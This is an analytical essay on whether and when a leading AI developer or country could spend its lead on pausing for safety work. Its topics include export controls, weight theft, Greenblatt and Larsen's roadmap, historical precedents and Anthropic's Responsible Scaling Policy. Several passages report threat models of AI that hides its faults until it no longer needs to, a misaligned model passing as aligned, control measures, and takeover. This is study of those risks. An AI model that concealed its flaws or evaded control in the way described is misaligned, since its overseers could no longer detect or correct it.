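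Export controls delay the point at which China would overtake the United States. Doubling the American advantage in computing power, from 16-fold to 32-fold, would set China's unaided position back another 3.25 months and let the United States spend 6.5 more months at half pace. The distinction between a head start and a cost advantage in the investment models applies here too, because China can overcome a head start by copying, but not a shortage of chips that it is unable to buy or make.

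Some people in China see dependence on copying the leader as a weakness. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard for ByteDance to pull ahead. If American measures push other Chinese labs to give up distillation too, those labs may fall further behind at first but become harder to hold back later.

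### How a lead could end suddenly

In all these calculations the lead shrinks gradually, but a rival could erase it overnight by stealing a leading model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China had used rewards and coercion to obtain AI researchers, and that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips. Groups with the motive and methods to obtain researchers and chips in these ways would presumably also want weights.

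Theft of model weights does more damage to a leader that has slowed down. The thief gets the leader's best model at the time, but not the chips to run it widely or train the next one. If the US were moving at full speed, its advantage in computing power would gradually rebuild its lead. During a pause, the thief would stay level with the US until one of them made further progress. A leader that plans to use its lead to work on safety therefore has a stronger reason to protect its weights before slowing down.

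An algorithmic breakthrough could also end a lead, if only the laggard had it. By IFP's numbers, Chinese labs would need a method that made their computing power four to five times as effective to make up seven months. Epoch AI notes that a lab with few chips can catch up in different ways, but only finding better algorithms and data faster than its rivals gives it a chance to overtake them. Copying mainly helps it catch up, though catching up puts it in a better position to overtake the leader.

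Such a breakthrough is more likely to come from the US, because labs with more chips can test more ideas. It would also be hard to keep secret for long. American labs have adopted Chinese innovations, and if both sides use the same improvement, the difference in computing power matters as much as before. One side could still find a large improvement and use it before the other understands it, and a slower leader would have less time to respond.

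A rival that expects to lose can also attack the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage another state's AI project if it were moving towards overwhelming power, for example with cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter any state from trying to dominate the others.

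A longer lead may not always be safer. Export controls and secrecy may lengthen the US lead, but they also give China more reason to fear being left behind for good and less information about what American labs are doing. A rival that cannot tell whether the leader has slowed down may act as if it has not. To keep its lead through a slowdown, the leader would then have to let rivals see that it had slowed down while keeping its weights and methods secret.

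## When should a lead be spent, and what would the time buy?

A leader with only a few months to spare would probably get the most safety research done by using them late, when AI can do much of the work. This plan fails if the lead has disappeared by then or if the leader doesn't pause development. Even if it works, it provides only months for safety work that would take years by most estimates.

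### Time that has to be filled

In Zhao's example, the firm learns its project's income after a year whether or not it does anything. Suppose instead that it might not learn the income. If it waits a year and learns nothing, it invests anyway and collects its $16 one year late, which is worth $14.55 today. If it does learn the income, waiting is worth $30. Waiting therefore beats investing now only if the chance of learning the income is above about 9 percent. If learning it also requires a study that costs $5 today, the chance has to be above about 42 percent.

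AI developers learn some things just by waiting. They see how the models in use behave, what their rivals release and how governments react, and they may learn from accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. But Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that an AI that understands its situation might hide its faults until it no longer needs to. Waiting doesn't reveal a fault like that in time, so someone has to look for it.

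Amodei would use the extra year or two he hopes for to work on alignment, with independent evaluators checking the work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project have drafted a longer list, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They would also work on control, which means keeping a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. They would have AI help gain more time by designing devices that let countries verify an agreement and by demonstrating the dangers to governments. They also consider weapons research that might lengthen a country's lead, though they call it obviously dangerous.

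A developer would spend some of the time on work that produces no new knowledge. Kokotajlo compares a safe AI to a car with seat belts, which costs more to build than a car without them. If training a model safely takes longer, the developer needs that extra time for every new model.

### The case for spending it late

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their roadmap, which they describe as a very rough draft, for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. At first the company keeps building at full speed while it prepares. Once AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive, the company puts more effort into safety but continues to advance. It spends most of its lead on a pause once its models can automate both AI research and safety research.

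When the company trusts those models enough, it hands them the job of building their successors and managing the risks. It keeps part of the lead for this stage, because the models will need time for safety work too, and competitors will still be racing.

The main reason to spend a lead later is that AI speeds up safety research more as it improves. By then, researchers can also study the models that worry them instead of weaker ones. The next table shows how much work a leader could do in a six-month pause, measured in months of work without AI.

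| Speed of AI on the tasks it takes over | If AI can speed up everything | If a fifth of the work stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times human speed | 18 months | 13 months |
| 10 times | 60 months | 21 months |
| 30 times | 180 months | 26 months |

The last column is closer to what Greenblatt and Larsen expect. They think people would have to understand the AI's research before relying on it, and that this would determine how fast the work went. They would therefore pause at that level of capability, since a smarter model would still have to wait for its human supervisors.

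The level depends on what AI is good at. If safety needs conceptual research that is hard to check, and AI is much worse at that than at programming, the company will have to build a far more powerful model before it can automate safety research. According to the summary, Greenblatt and Larsen assume, without saying so, that the danger stays fairly low until the pause begins. If control fails earlier, the company takes its biggest risk before it pauses.

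Greenblatt and Larsen recommend this plan as the best use of too little time, but they don't claim that it makes AI safe. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome.

### The case for spending it early

Suppose the leader can pause only once, for six months, either when AI works at 3 times human speed or later, when it works at 10 times. If AI can speed up all of the work, the later pause yields 60 months of human work instead of 18, so it is the better bet if the chance that it will happen is above 30 percent. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, that chance has to be above 60 percent.

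It could easily be lower. A rival might steal the leader's model or find a better method first, and the leader among American companies changes every few weeks. The company also has to notice when it has reached the point where it planned to stop. Kokotajlo says that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, has largely stopped publishing scores because its tests are now too easy for the best models. The faster AI improves, the less time a company has to run new tests before passing the point they are meant to detect.

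The company might also notice and carry on. Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI companies to go past the levels at which those companies ought to pause. They predict that most companies will hand over to AI by default, without ever deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what the models are doing. A company that slows down a little now at least finds out whether its managers and investors will accept the delay.

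Greenblatt and Larsen would slow down earlier in some circumstances. If control stops working before AI can automate safety research, they think the company should pause at the highest capability level it can still control, though they would accept some risk at this point to save more time for later. A company with a very long lead has time to pause at both points. An early slowdown uses up almost none of the lead if the laggard advances mainly by stealing or copying the leader's work.

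For example, if a leader with a seven-month lead slowed to half pace, and the laggard lost 90 percent of whatever progress the leader gave up, the lead would last 140 months. The leader could then move at whatever speed the laggard could manage alone and would have more time at every stage.

The main argument against an early pause is that chips keep accumulating. Kokotajlo warns that if countries stopped AI research for some years and then resumed racing, they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, so the race would be faster than before. An early pause could therefore shorten the final stretch, when each month is most valuable. Limits on new chips would reduce this problem.

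A leader could also spend more than its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss a company that stops advancing, lets its rivals overtake it, puts everything into safety research and gives the results to whoever is then in the lead. This would show governments that the company was serious. But the new leader might not use the methods, and few chief executives would agree to lose the race on purpose.

### A lead in months and a lead in capability

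A leader that plans to pause late needs to know how long its lead will be then. Once AI begins to do the research, that lead may differ greatly from today's.

Suppose that ordinary research adds 1 point a month to a developer's capability, and research done mostly by AI adds 4. The leader has just reached 100 points, the level at which AI can take over, and the laggard is at 94. Both keep going at full speed. Six months later, the lead depends on who has been able to speed up:

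| What happens | Leader | Laggard | Gap in points | Months for laggard to reach leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 106 | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Leader speeds up now, laggard when it reaches 100 | 124 | 100 | 24 | 6 |
| Leader speeds up now, laggard never does | 124 | 100 | 24 | 24 |
| Both speed up now | 124 | 118 | 6 | 1.5 |

If each developer speeds up when it reaches 100, the lead is still six months, but the gap in capability is four times as large. This could give the leader much more power over its rival without giving it any more time. The leader would also forgo 4 points of progress for each month it paused, instead of 1.

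If the laggard lacked the chips to run enough AI researchers, it might never speed up, and the leader would have two years. Both might speed up at once if the laggard could copy the leader's methods or rent its models. The gap in points would then look as safe as before, but the laggard could close it in six weeks. A leader that wants to pause late therefore has a reason to keep its research models to itself, even if it sells everything else.

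Faster research also changes how much safety work accompanies each gain in capability. If AI does its share of the work four times as fast, but a fifth of safety research stays at human speed, safety research as a whole goes only 2.5 times as fast while capability grows four times as fast. Each new point of capability then gets about 63 percent as much safety work as before.

The leader could restore the old balance by slowing to 2.5 points a month. If the laggard speeds up when it reaches 100, it then gains 1.5 points a month on the leader and closes the 24-point gap in 16 months. A leader can therefore spend its lead gradually through the fast period. This is better than Greenblatt and Larsen's single pause if each level of capability brings its own problems, but worse if most of the useful work becomes possible only at one level.

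### How much time the plans ask for

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts four plans by how much political will they need. With strong international cooperation (Plan A), the world would spend about ten years on safety work. If the US government secured a lead for this work (Plan B), there would be one to three years to do it. A leading company acting on its own (Plan C) would have two to nine months. In Plan D, nobody slows down much, and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

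If China kept its pace, the current US lead would cover most of the range for Plan C but none of it for Plan B. In the AI Futures Project's version of Plan B, the US also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage.

Kokotajlo calls Plan C "burn the lead" and thinks it would gain a few months at most. He thinks it's absurd to suggest that three months could be enough. He expects the work to take more than a year and isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. If only people did the research, he thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough. He thinks a billion aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could plausibly finish in a few years.

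Those researchers would do 100 billion years of work every year, or 25 billion in three months. If labour were the only limit, it is hard to see why three months would be hopeless and three years plausible. Kokotajlo answers that some steps have to happen one after another. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence (AI that is better than people at everything), reassess, and start again with a different design. More AI researchers would shorten these steps only up to a point. If he is right, the same amount of labour achieves less when a huge AI workforce does it in a short pause than when it is spread over a longer period.

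*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) turns Plan A into a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without government action, it would arrive in 2030. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

The two governments first take control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect. They forbid AI companies from letting AI rapidly improve itself. From the early 2030s they raise a common ceiling on capabilities, and in the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts. They rely on control to keep this AI safe, and use it to work out how to align something smarter. If the problem is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

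The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why its planners didn't choose a longer delay. Agreements between rivals tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran and the New START arms treaty did. The planners think that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Better chips and methods would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on much smaller computers, which inspectors could miss. The ten years therefore reflect both how long the planners expect a deal to hold and how long they expect alignment to take.

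Unlike Plan C, Plan A would in effect trade the American lead for China's restraint. Companies would have to publish their research, and the AI Futures Project expects dozens of them around the world to catch up. Alexander argues that China would accept partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. A leader that slows down alone can get only seven months of delay from a seven-month lead, but trading that lead for a rival's restraint might gain ten years if the rival keeps the agreement.

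A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also acknowledges that the US would give up its lead. It sets no date and would prevent superintelligence until developers could build it safely.

Trading a lead still takes time. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop. A seven-month lead lasts 14 months at half pace, which might be just long enough. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because slowing American AI also slows Chinese AI. But the planners put the chance of anything like Plan A at only 5 to 20 percent, so a leader that counts on a trade may use up its lead and gain only the delay.

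### What is a month worth?

Kokotajlo bases his estimates on reasoning about hidden failures and repeated setbacks, not on a measured rate of progress in safety research. Amodei's figure of a year or two is also a judgement. The most useful missing evidence would show how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk from the next model, and how much AI speeds up that research.

Evidence that AI speeds up capabilities research is weak evidence that it will speed up safety research. Kokotajlo points out that it is fairly easy to see whether capabilities research has worked, because the resulting models perform better. Developers can use that feedback to train AIs to do the research. If a misaligned model can pass for an aligned one, safety research gives much less reliable feedback, and AI may be slower to become good at it. That would weaken the case for spending a lead late, because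 the large gains in speed would come mainly in capabilities research.

Kokotajlo's own odds imply a rough rate at which delay reduces risk. He thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the world follows Plan A. A fall from 50 to 15 percent over ten years averages about 0.3 percentage points a month. This probably overstates the effect of delay, since Plan A also changes how openly companies work and how well governments can check them. The months are also unlikely to be equally useful.

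In Gan's model, a rate of 0.3 points would be just enough to justify a month of delay under the common rule, but a lab acting alone would need about 8.3 points. Gan's figures and Kokotajlo's odds rest on different assumptions, so they can only be compared loosely. Still, a month of delay could be far more productive than Kokotajlo's odds imply and not be worthwhile for a company that slows down alone.

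## Have leaders used a lead to wait?

Leaders have sometimes waited, but rarely for long once a rival appeared. The US government chose to build a hydrogen bomb although it had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. Google kept its chatbots from the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic withheld a model with dangerous hacking skills, and OpenAI matched those skills within weeks. Anthropic has promised to pause if it has a large enough lead over its rivals, but under conditions so strict that they may never be met.

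### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. The US then had roughly 200 atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had almost none. Some American physicists, above all Edward Teller, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which would be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs in the stockpile.

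The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether the US should make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, all eight members present advised against it, though they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six thought the US should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the US to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one.

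They objected partly on moral grounds, because the only use they saw for such a large bomb was to kill civilians in enormous numbers. They also argued that the US could safely hold back, because if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb first and used it, the US could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs. In the terms of the investment models, they thought the first-mover advantage was small, so the US could wait even if it might lose the race.

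The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the US did not. On January 31, 1950, President Truman met his advisers for a few minutes. By their accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said the US had no choice. He announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue.

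American officials knew they were ahead in atomic bombs, but not whether they were ahead on the hydrogen bomb. Two days after Truman announced his decision, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb during the war and had spied for the Soviet Union. It later turned out that neither country had a design that would work. Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found one in early 1951. Soviet physicists had been working on hydrogen weapons since the 1940s, so Truman's decision did not start the Soviet programme.

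| Test | Date | Explosive yield |
|---|---|---|
| US, first full-scale hydrogen device | November 1952 | 10.4 megatons |
| Soviet Union, first bomb using fusion fuel | August 1953 | 0.4 megatons |
| US, largest hydrogen bomb test | March 1954 | 15 megatons |
| Soviet Union, first full-scale hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1.6 megatons |

The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a different design that was hard to scale up, so the American lead in full-scale weapons was about three years.

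In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, considers what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He supposes that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have prompted the US to start its own programme. Even on pessimistic assumptions, he concludes, the two countries would have had full-scale hydrogen bombs at about the same time. Until then, the US would have had a large stockpile of atomic bombs, including a type it tested in 1952 at half a megaton, a higher yield than that of the Soviet bomb of 1953. York thinks it more likely that the Soviet Union would have taken longer without American tests to spur it on.

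The dates roughly support York. The US ran its first full-scale test 33 months after Truman's decision. If it had started in August 1953 and taken as long, it would have tested in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. If it had needed only the 20 months it took to go from Ulam and Teller's design to the test, it would have tested in April 1955, seven months before the Soviet Union.

But nobody had this design in 1950, and it came from the programme that York's alternative would have postponed, so a late start might have taken longer than either calculation allows. It is also unclear what the US would have gained by waiting. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on regardless. Waiting would probably have done the US little harm, but Sakharov's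 account suggests that it would not have stopped the Soviet bomb, and Truman could not have known either of these things in 1950.

### Google before ChatGPT

In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. By 2021, Google had a fluent chatbot called LaMDA, which it demonstrated but did not release. Two of the engineers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pushed for a release and left that year to found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups try a restricted version of LaMDA.

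Google's managers worried that a chatbot would make false or offensive statements, and that people would hold Google to a higher standard than a start-up because they relied on it for facts. But Google's caution can't be attributed to safety alone, because the managers also had a commercial reason to wait. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could reduce that income.

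OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a staff meeting two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that Google had similar technology but still defended the slower approach. Dean said that Google had more to lose than a small company if its chatbot made things up.

Google may already have lost its lead by then. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022 and released it the following March after months of safety work. Google could not see this while it was deciding how long to wait. Like a player in Ekström and Wang's model, it may have taken the lack of a visible rival to mean it had none.

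Google then changed course quickly. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google planned to show more than 20 new AI products that year, speed up its safety reviews and "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard thought it was not ready, and that a manager overruled a risk assessment that advised against the launch.

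By waiting, Google lost the chance to be first in a market that ChatGPT came to dominate, but it kept its place at the frontier. By April 2026, it was level with OpenAI and Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index. Its caution lasted only until a rival released a popular chatbot. Whatever effect the delay had on safety, it did not give Google a lasting process for releasing chatbots carefully, because managers loosened the process as soon as it became a disadvantage.

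### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave access only to chosen partners, most of which maintained important software or infrastructure, and asked them to use the model for defence. It offered up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release this model to the public, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had better safeguards.

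The purpose was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers could find them with a similar model. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing of dangerous capabilities, spoke of preparing for a world in which such abilities would be widely available in 6 to 24 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after 16 days. The UK's AI Security Institute gave both models the same tests:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
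|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks completed | 69% | 71% |
| Complete attacks on a simulated company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |

The differences are within the margin of error, so on these tests Anthropic's lead was about two weeks, counting from the announcement of Mythos to the release of GPT-5.5. The true lead may have been longer, since Anthropic had used Mythos internally before announcing it, but OpenAI had also had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

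Anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription could now use a comparable model, although OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and gave vetted security experts a less restricted version. Access to the model's full abilities therefore spread more slowly than access to the model itself. Models that anyone can download and modify lagged further behind. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026, matches the cyber skills of American models from January or February, before Mythos.

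The delay still did some good. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in April that it had fixed 271 flaws Mythos had found. Those repairs remained useful after GPT-5.5 came out. A leader that does this kind of work keeps the benefit even if its lead disappears, but one that only postpones a release may gain nothing once a rival releases a similar model.

The US government then made both companies wait. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to postpone its full release and divide access into tiers. A company has less reason to fear preemption while it waits if the government is also holding back its rival. But Nolan says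 these interventions had few rules and little transparency, so neither company could plan around them.

Anthropic delayed only the release of Mythos. It kept using the model and developing stronger ones. None of this shows that a company would stop building more capable AI because it was ahead.

### A promise to pause while ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a promise about development that applies only in special circumstances. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause whenever it could not keep those risks acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, has an appendix that sets out what Anthropic will do if it is in the lead.

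The commitment applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as long as it needs to make that argument, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

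AI counts as "highly capable" under the policy only if it could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The policy therefore reserves Anthropic's lead for a late stage, as Greenblatt and Larsen recommend. It doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant or what counts as "soon".

The policy also sets a higher standard for starting a pause than for ending one. Anthropic needs clear evidence about its competitors before the commitment applies, but it can resume as soon as it stops believing its lead is significant. Companies keep their best models secret for months, so this evidence will be hard to get. If the leading American companies stay only weeks apart, Anthropic may never have to pause under this rule.

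The appendix has another commitment for a close race. If every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. But neither commitment requires Anthropic to wait if one competitor is close behind and careless, which is when the models of preemption predict that a leader will be least able to wait.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards than before and promises stricter ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals adopt them too. Earlier versions of the policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax because of a rival. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass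 one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

### Why Anthropic made the pause conditional

In its defence, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

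Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gives a more specific reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by governments once they reached certain capabilities. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance the models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong defences in that time unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or slowed down as much in some other way, and no AI company has a lead that long.

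Karnofsky also expects a long "grey zone" in which Anthropic can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. In May 2025, for example, the company strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused then, most people would see it as a false alarm. He doesn't rule out pausing to warn people in other circumstances, and he thinks that developers far ahead of everyone else might be able to slow down somewhat.

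Critics object more to what Anthropic had led people to expect than to its reasoning. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to change course. The commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to a pause if it can change the policy whenever pausing becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what.

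In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but thinks it will make companies and governments less willing to trust such promises. Losing that trust is a serious problem in a race, because a leader's restraint can persuade a rival to hold back only if the rival expects the restraint to last.

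Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think honesty about this is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had passed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. The new rule creates a similar problem by giving Anthropic a reason to conclude that its rivals are close.

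Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the rule about a lead unchanged. It adds that the company would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which allows Anthropic to wait without a lead but doesn't require it to.

### How much waiting companies have done since

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work since July 2026, but neither did so because it had reached a particular lead. Axios reports that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI was responding to an accident, at a time when the leading American companies were close together. A leader may therefore find it easier to stop after something has gone wrong than beforehand because it has time to spare.

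Anthropic planned its delays. In November 2026, it postponed one of its pretraining runs by six weeks while the rest of its research continued. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a model. Anthropic also agreed to try a 14-day waiting period before using a significantly better new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

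Lifland reports AI Futures Project estimates of how much such measures would slow progress. These are medians from a wide range of possible outcomes, and they assume that the waiting periods stay in force while AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
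| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the project thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic can work on better methods during the postponement and then use them in the run, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day period, partly because it lets the company practise this way of slowing down. If Anthropic is months ahead of Chinese developers, these steps use only a small part of that lead.

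Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. The known delays support a modest version of Amodei's claim. They show that a company near the front will accept weeks of delay, but not that it will accept months.

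### How far ahead is far enough?

Countries have not decided how large a lead is enough either. Qian argues that the difficulty is more psychological than technical. Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones, yet commentators have continued to say that China is catching up or might win. People who want to avoid regulation can always find another measure on which China looks strong. As a result, Americans judge how large the lead should be by how threatened they feel.

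Qian calls these worries the "but China" bundle. Some are about AI's inputs, such as talent, electricity and data. The rest are about adoption, such as how many people use Chinese models and how quickly businesses adopt them. On this second view, the US is good at frontier models and China is good at everything else, so the US cannot risk its only advantage.

Qian replies that people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for capabilities, and single examples for the general pattern. For instance, a few famous researchers have returned to China from the US, but leading Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

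News coverage often combines these measures, as Qian describes. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) says that American companies are still months ahead in performance, but that China is closing the gap in other ways. Chinese open models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, and some could do about 75 percent of the engineering tasks that one company tracked, at a fifth of the cost of American models. Those figures matter for business competition, but are weak evidence of who would be first to build an AI that could cause a catastrophe.

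The word "lead" adds to the confusion because it can refer to different advantages. Graham Webster of Stanford suggests in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that each country has a lead if users can do something with its models that they can't do with the other country's. American models can do harder tasks, while Chinese models can run on users' own computers without the developer's permission. A country will probably never slow down if it must first be ahead in every respect.

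Chinese developers have been less confident than many Americans fear. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. All three were assuming that the US would keep advancing, so their views do not show how long China would need if the US slowed down.

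People who want to widen the lead before slowing down reply that a larger lead makes any slowdown safer. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with better protection against theft, could widen the US lead over the next three to five years. But Amodei expects AI to become much more dangerous within 6 to 12 months, so a country that waited for these measures to take full effect would slow down too late.

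In his November essay, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei backs three bills on chips but argues that the US is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that the US could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. If they are right, Qian's objection applies only to people who would put off the slowdown until the lead is larger.

A government could answer Qian's question with a number. Suppose it wanted to delay American progress by six months and keep two months in reserve. If China did not slow down at all, the US would need an eight-month lead. It would have one by ChinaTalk's estimate of about nine months, which allows for unreleased models, but not by Epoch AI's average of seven months. The right reserve is a matter of judgement, but a government that named one in advance could not raise the requirement each time it came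 close to meeting it.

### Refusing to slow down while ahead

President Trump has opposed a slowdown because the US is ahead. Kumari, citing Reuters, reports that he stressed the importance of keeping America's lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI wins". If the winner takes everything, a leader has little reason to slow down, since even a small risk of being overtaken is a risk of losing everything. But a large lead is also more valuable for safety in that case, because the leader will get only one chance to build the technology well.

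Trump would protect the lead because it is valuable, but David Sacks, who was his adviser on AI, would protect it because it is short. 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks as saying the US was only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts". Neither man says how much longer the lead would have to be before the US could use some of it to wait. Sacks is right that each month matters more when the lead is short, but this also applies to each month of safety work.

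American companies helped make the race with China a reason to avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The day after the 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, used a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America had to win the "AI War". Some people who make this argument believe it, as Transformer acknowledges, but it also helps companies that want government contracts or looser rules.

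Amodei's call for pacing brought the opposite accusation, that leaders want to slow down to protect their position. Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong as saying that the leading companies want to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Newcomers may struggle to pay for audits and safety tests that big companies can easily afford. The newspaper also points out that Amodei published his essay the day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company had signed enormous contracts for computing power. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

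Some Americans agree. Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat", and accuses Anthropic of using existential risk as marketing.

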